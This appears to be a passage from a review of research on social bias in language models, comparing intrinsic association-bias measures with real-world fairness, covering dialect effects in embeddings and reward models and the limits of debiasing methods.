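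Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared how well a system handles sentences about men and women. Cabello and colleagues instead looked at whether a system works equally well for different groups of users. They found no correlation between this kind of fairness and common measures of association bias in widely used language models.

They use an invented example to show why the two can be unrelated. Suppose southerners use *northern* as an insult, and northerners never use the word. A program that classifies sentences as positive or negative will learn that *northern* is negative, which is an association bias against northerners. If a developer removes the association, the program will miss some of the negative sentences that southerners write. It will work no better for northerners, because the word never appears in their sentences.

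The example assumes that each group uses such words in a particular way. If northerners often used *northern* in a neutral sense, removing the association would help them. Cabello and colleagues reviewed research in sociology and psychology and found little support for the general assumption that people use words for their own group differently from everyone else.

Yang's results include two more cases in which an intrinsic measure is misleading. An embedding model gave sentences in Standard American English and automatically generated versions in five other dialects a cosine similarity of over 0.98, yet language models reasoned less accurately in African American English. This is only a loose comparison, because the embedding model wasn't one of the models that answered the questions. Yang also examined reward models, which score a language model's answers during the later stages of training.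 They scored isolated tokens found only in African American English higher than tokens found only in the standard dialect. But when they scored full passages of reasoning, they often penalised African American English, depending on the task and the model.

Token vectors can still affect what a model does. Vig and colleagues, cited by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, found that the embedding layer, which holds these vectors, affected gender bias in generated text more than any other layer did. Ovalle and colleagues changed their models' choice of gendered words by training only the token vectors, as did Eluz and colleagues. So editing the vectors can change an application's behaviour even if a score computed from them predicts that behaviour poorly.

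Debiasing a model doesn't guarantee that it will treat people equally in practice. An and Rudinger cite their earlier work with two colleagues, in which they found that models still treated names differently after debiasing with leading methods. Shared subwords may contribute to such failures, but the weak correlations don't show that they do, because Katô and Miyao found equally weak correlations for word2vec, which doesn't use subwords.
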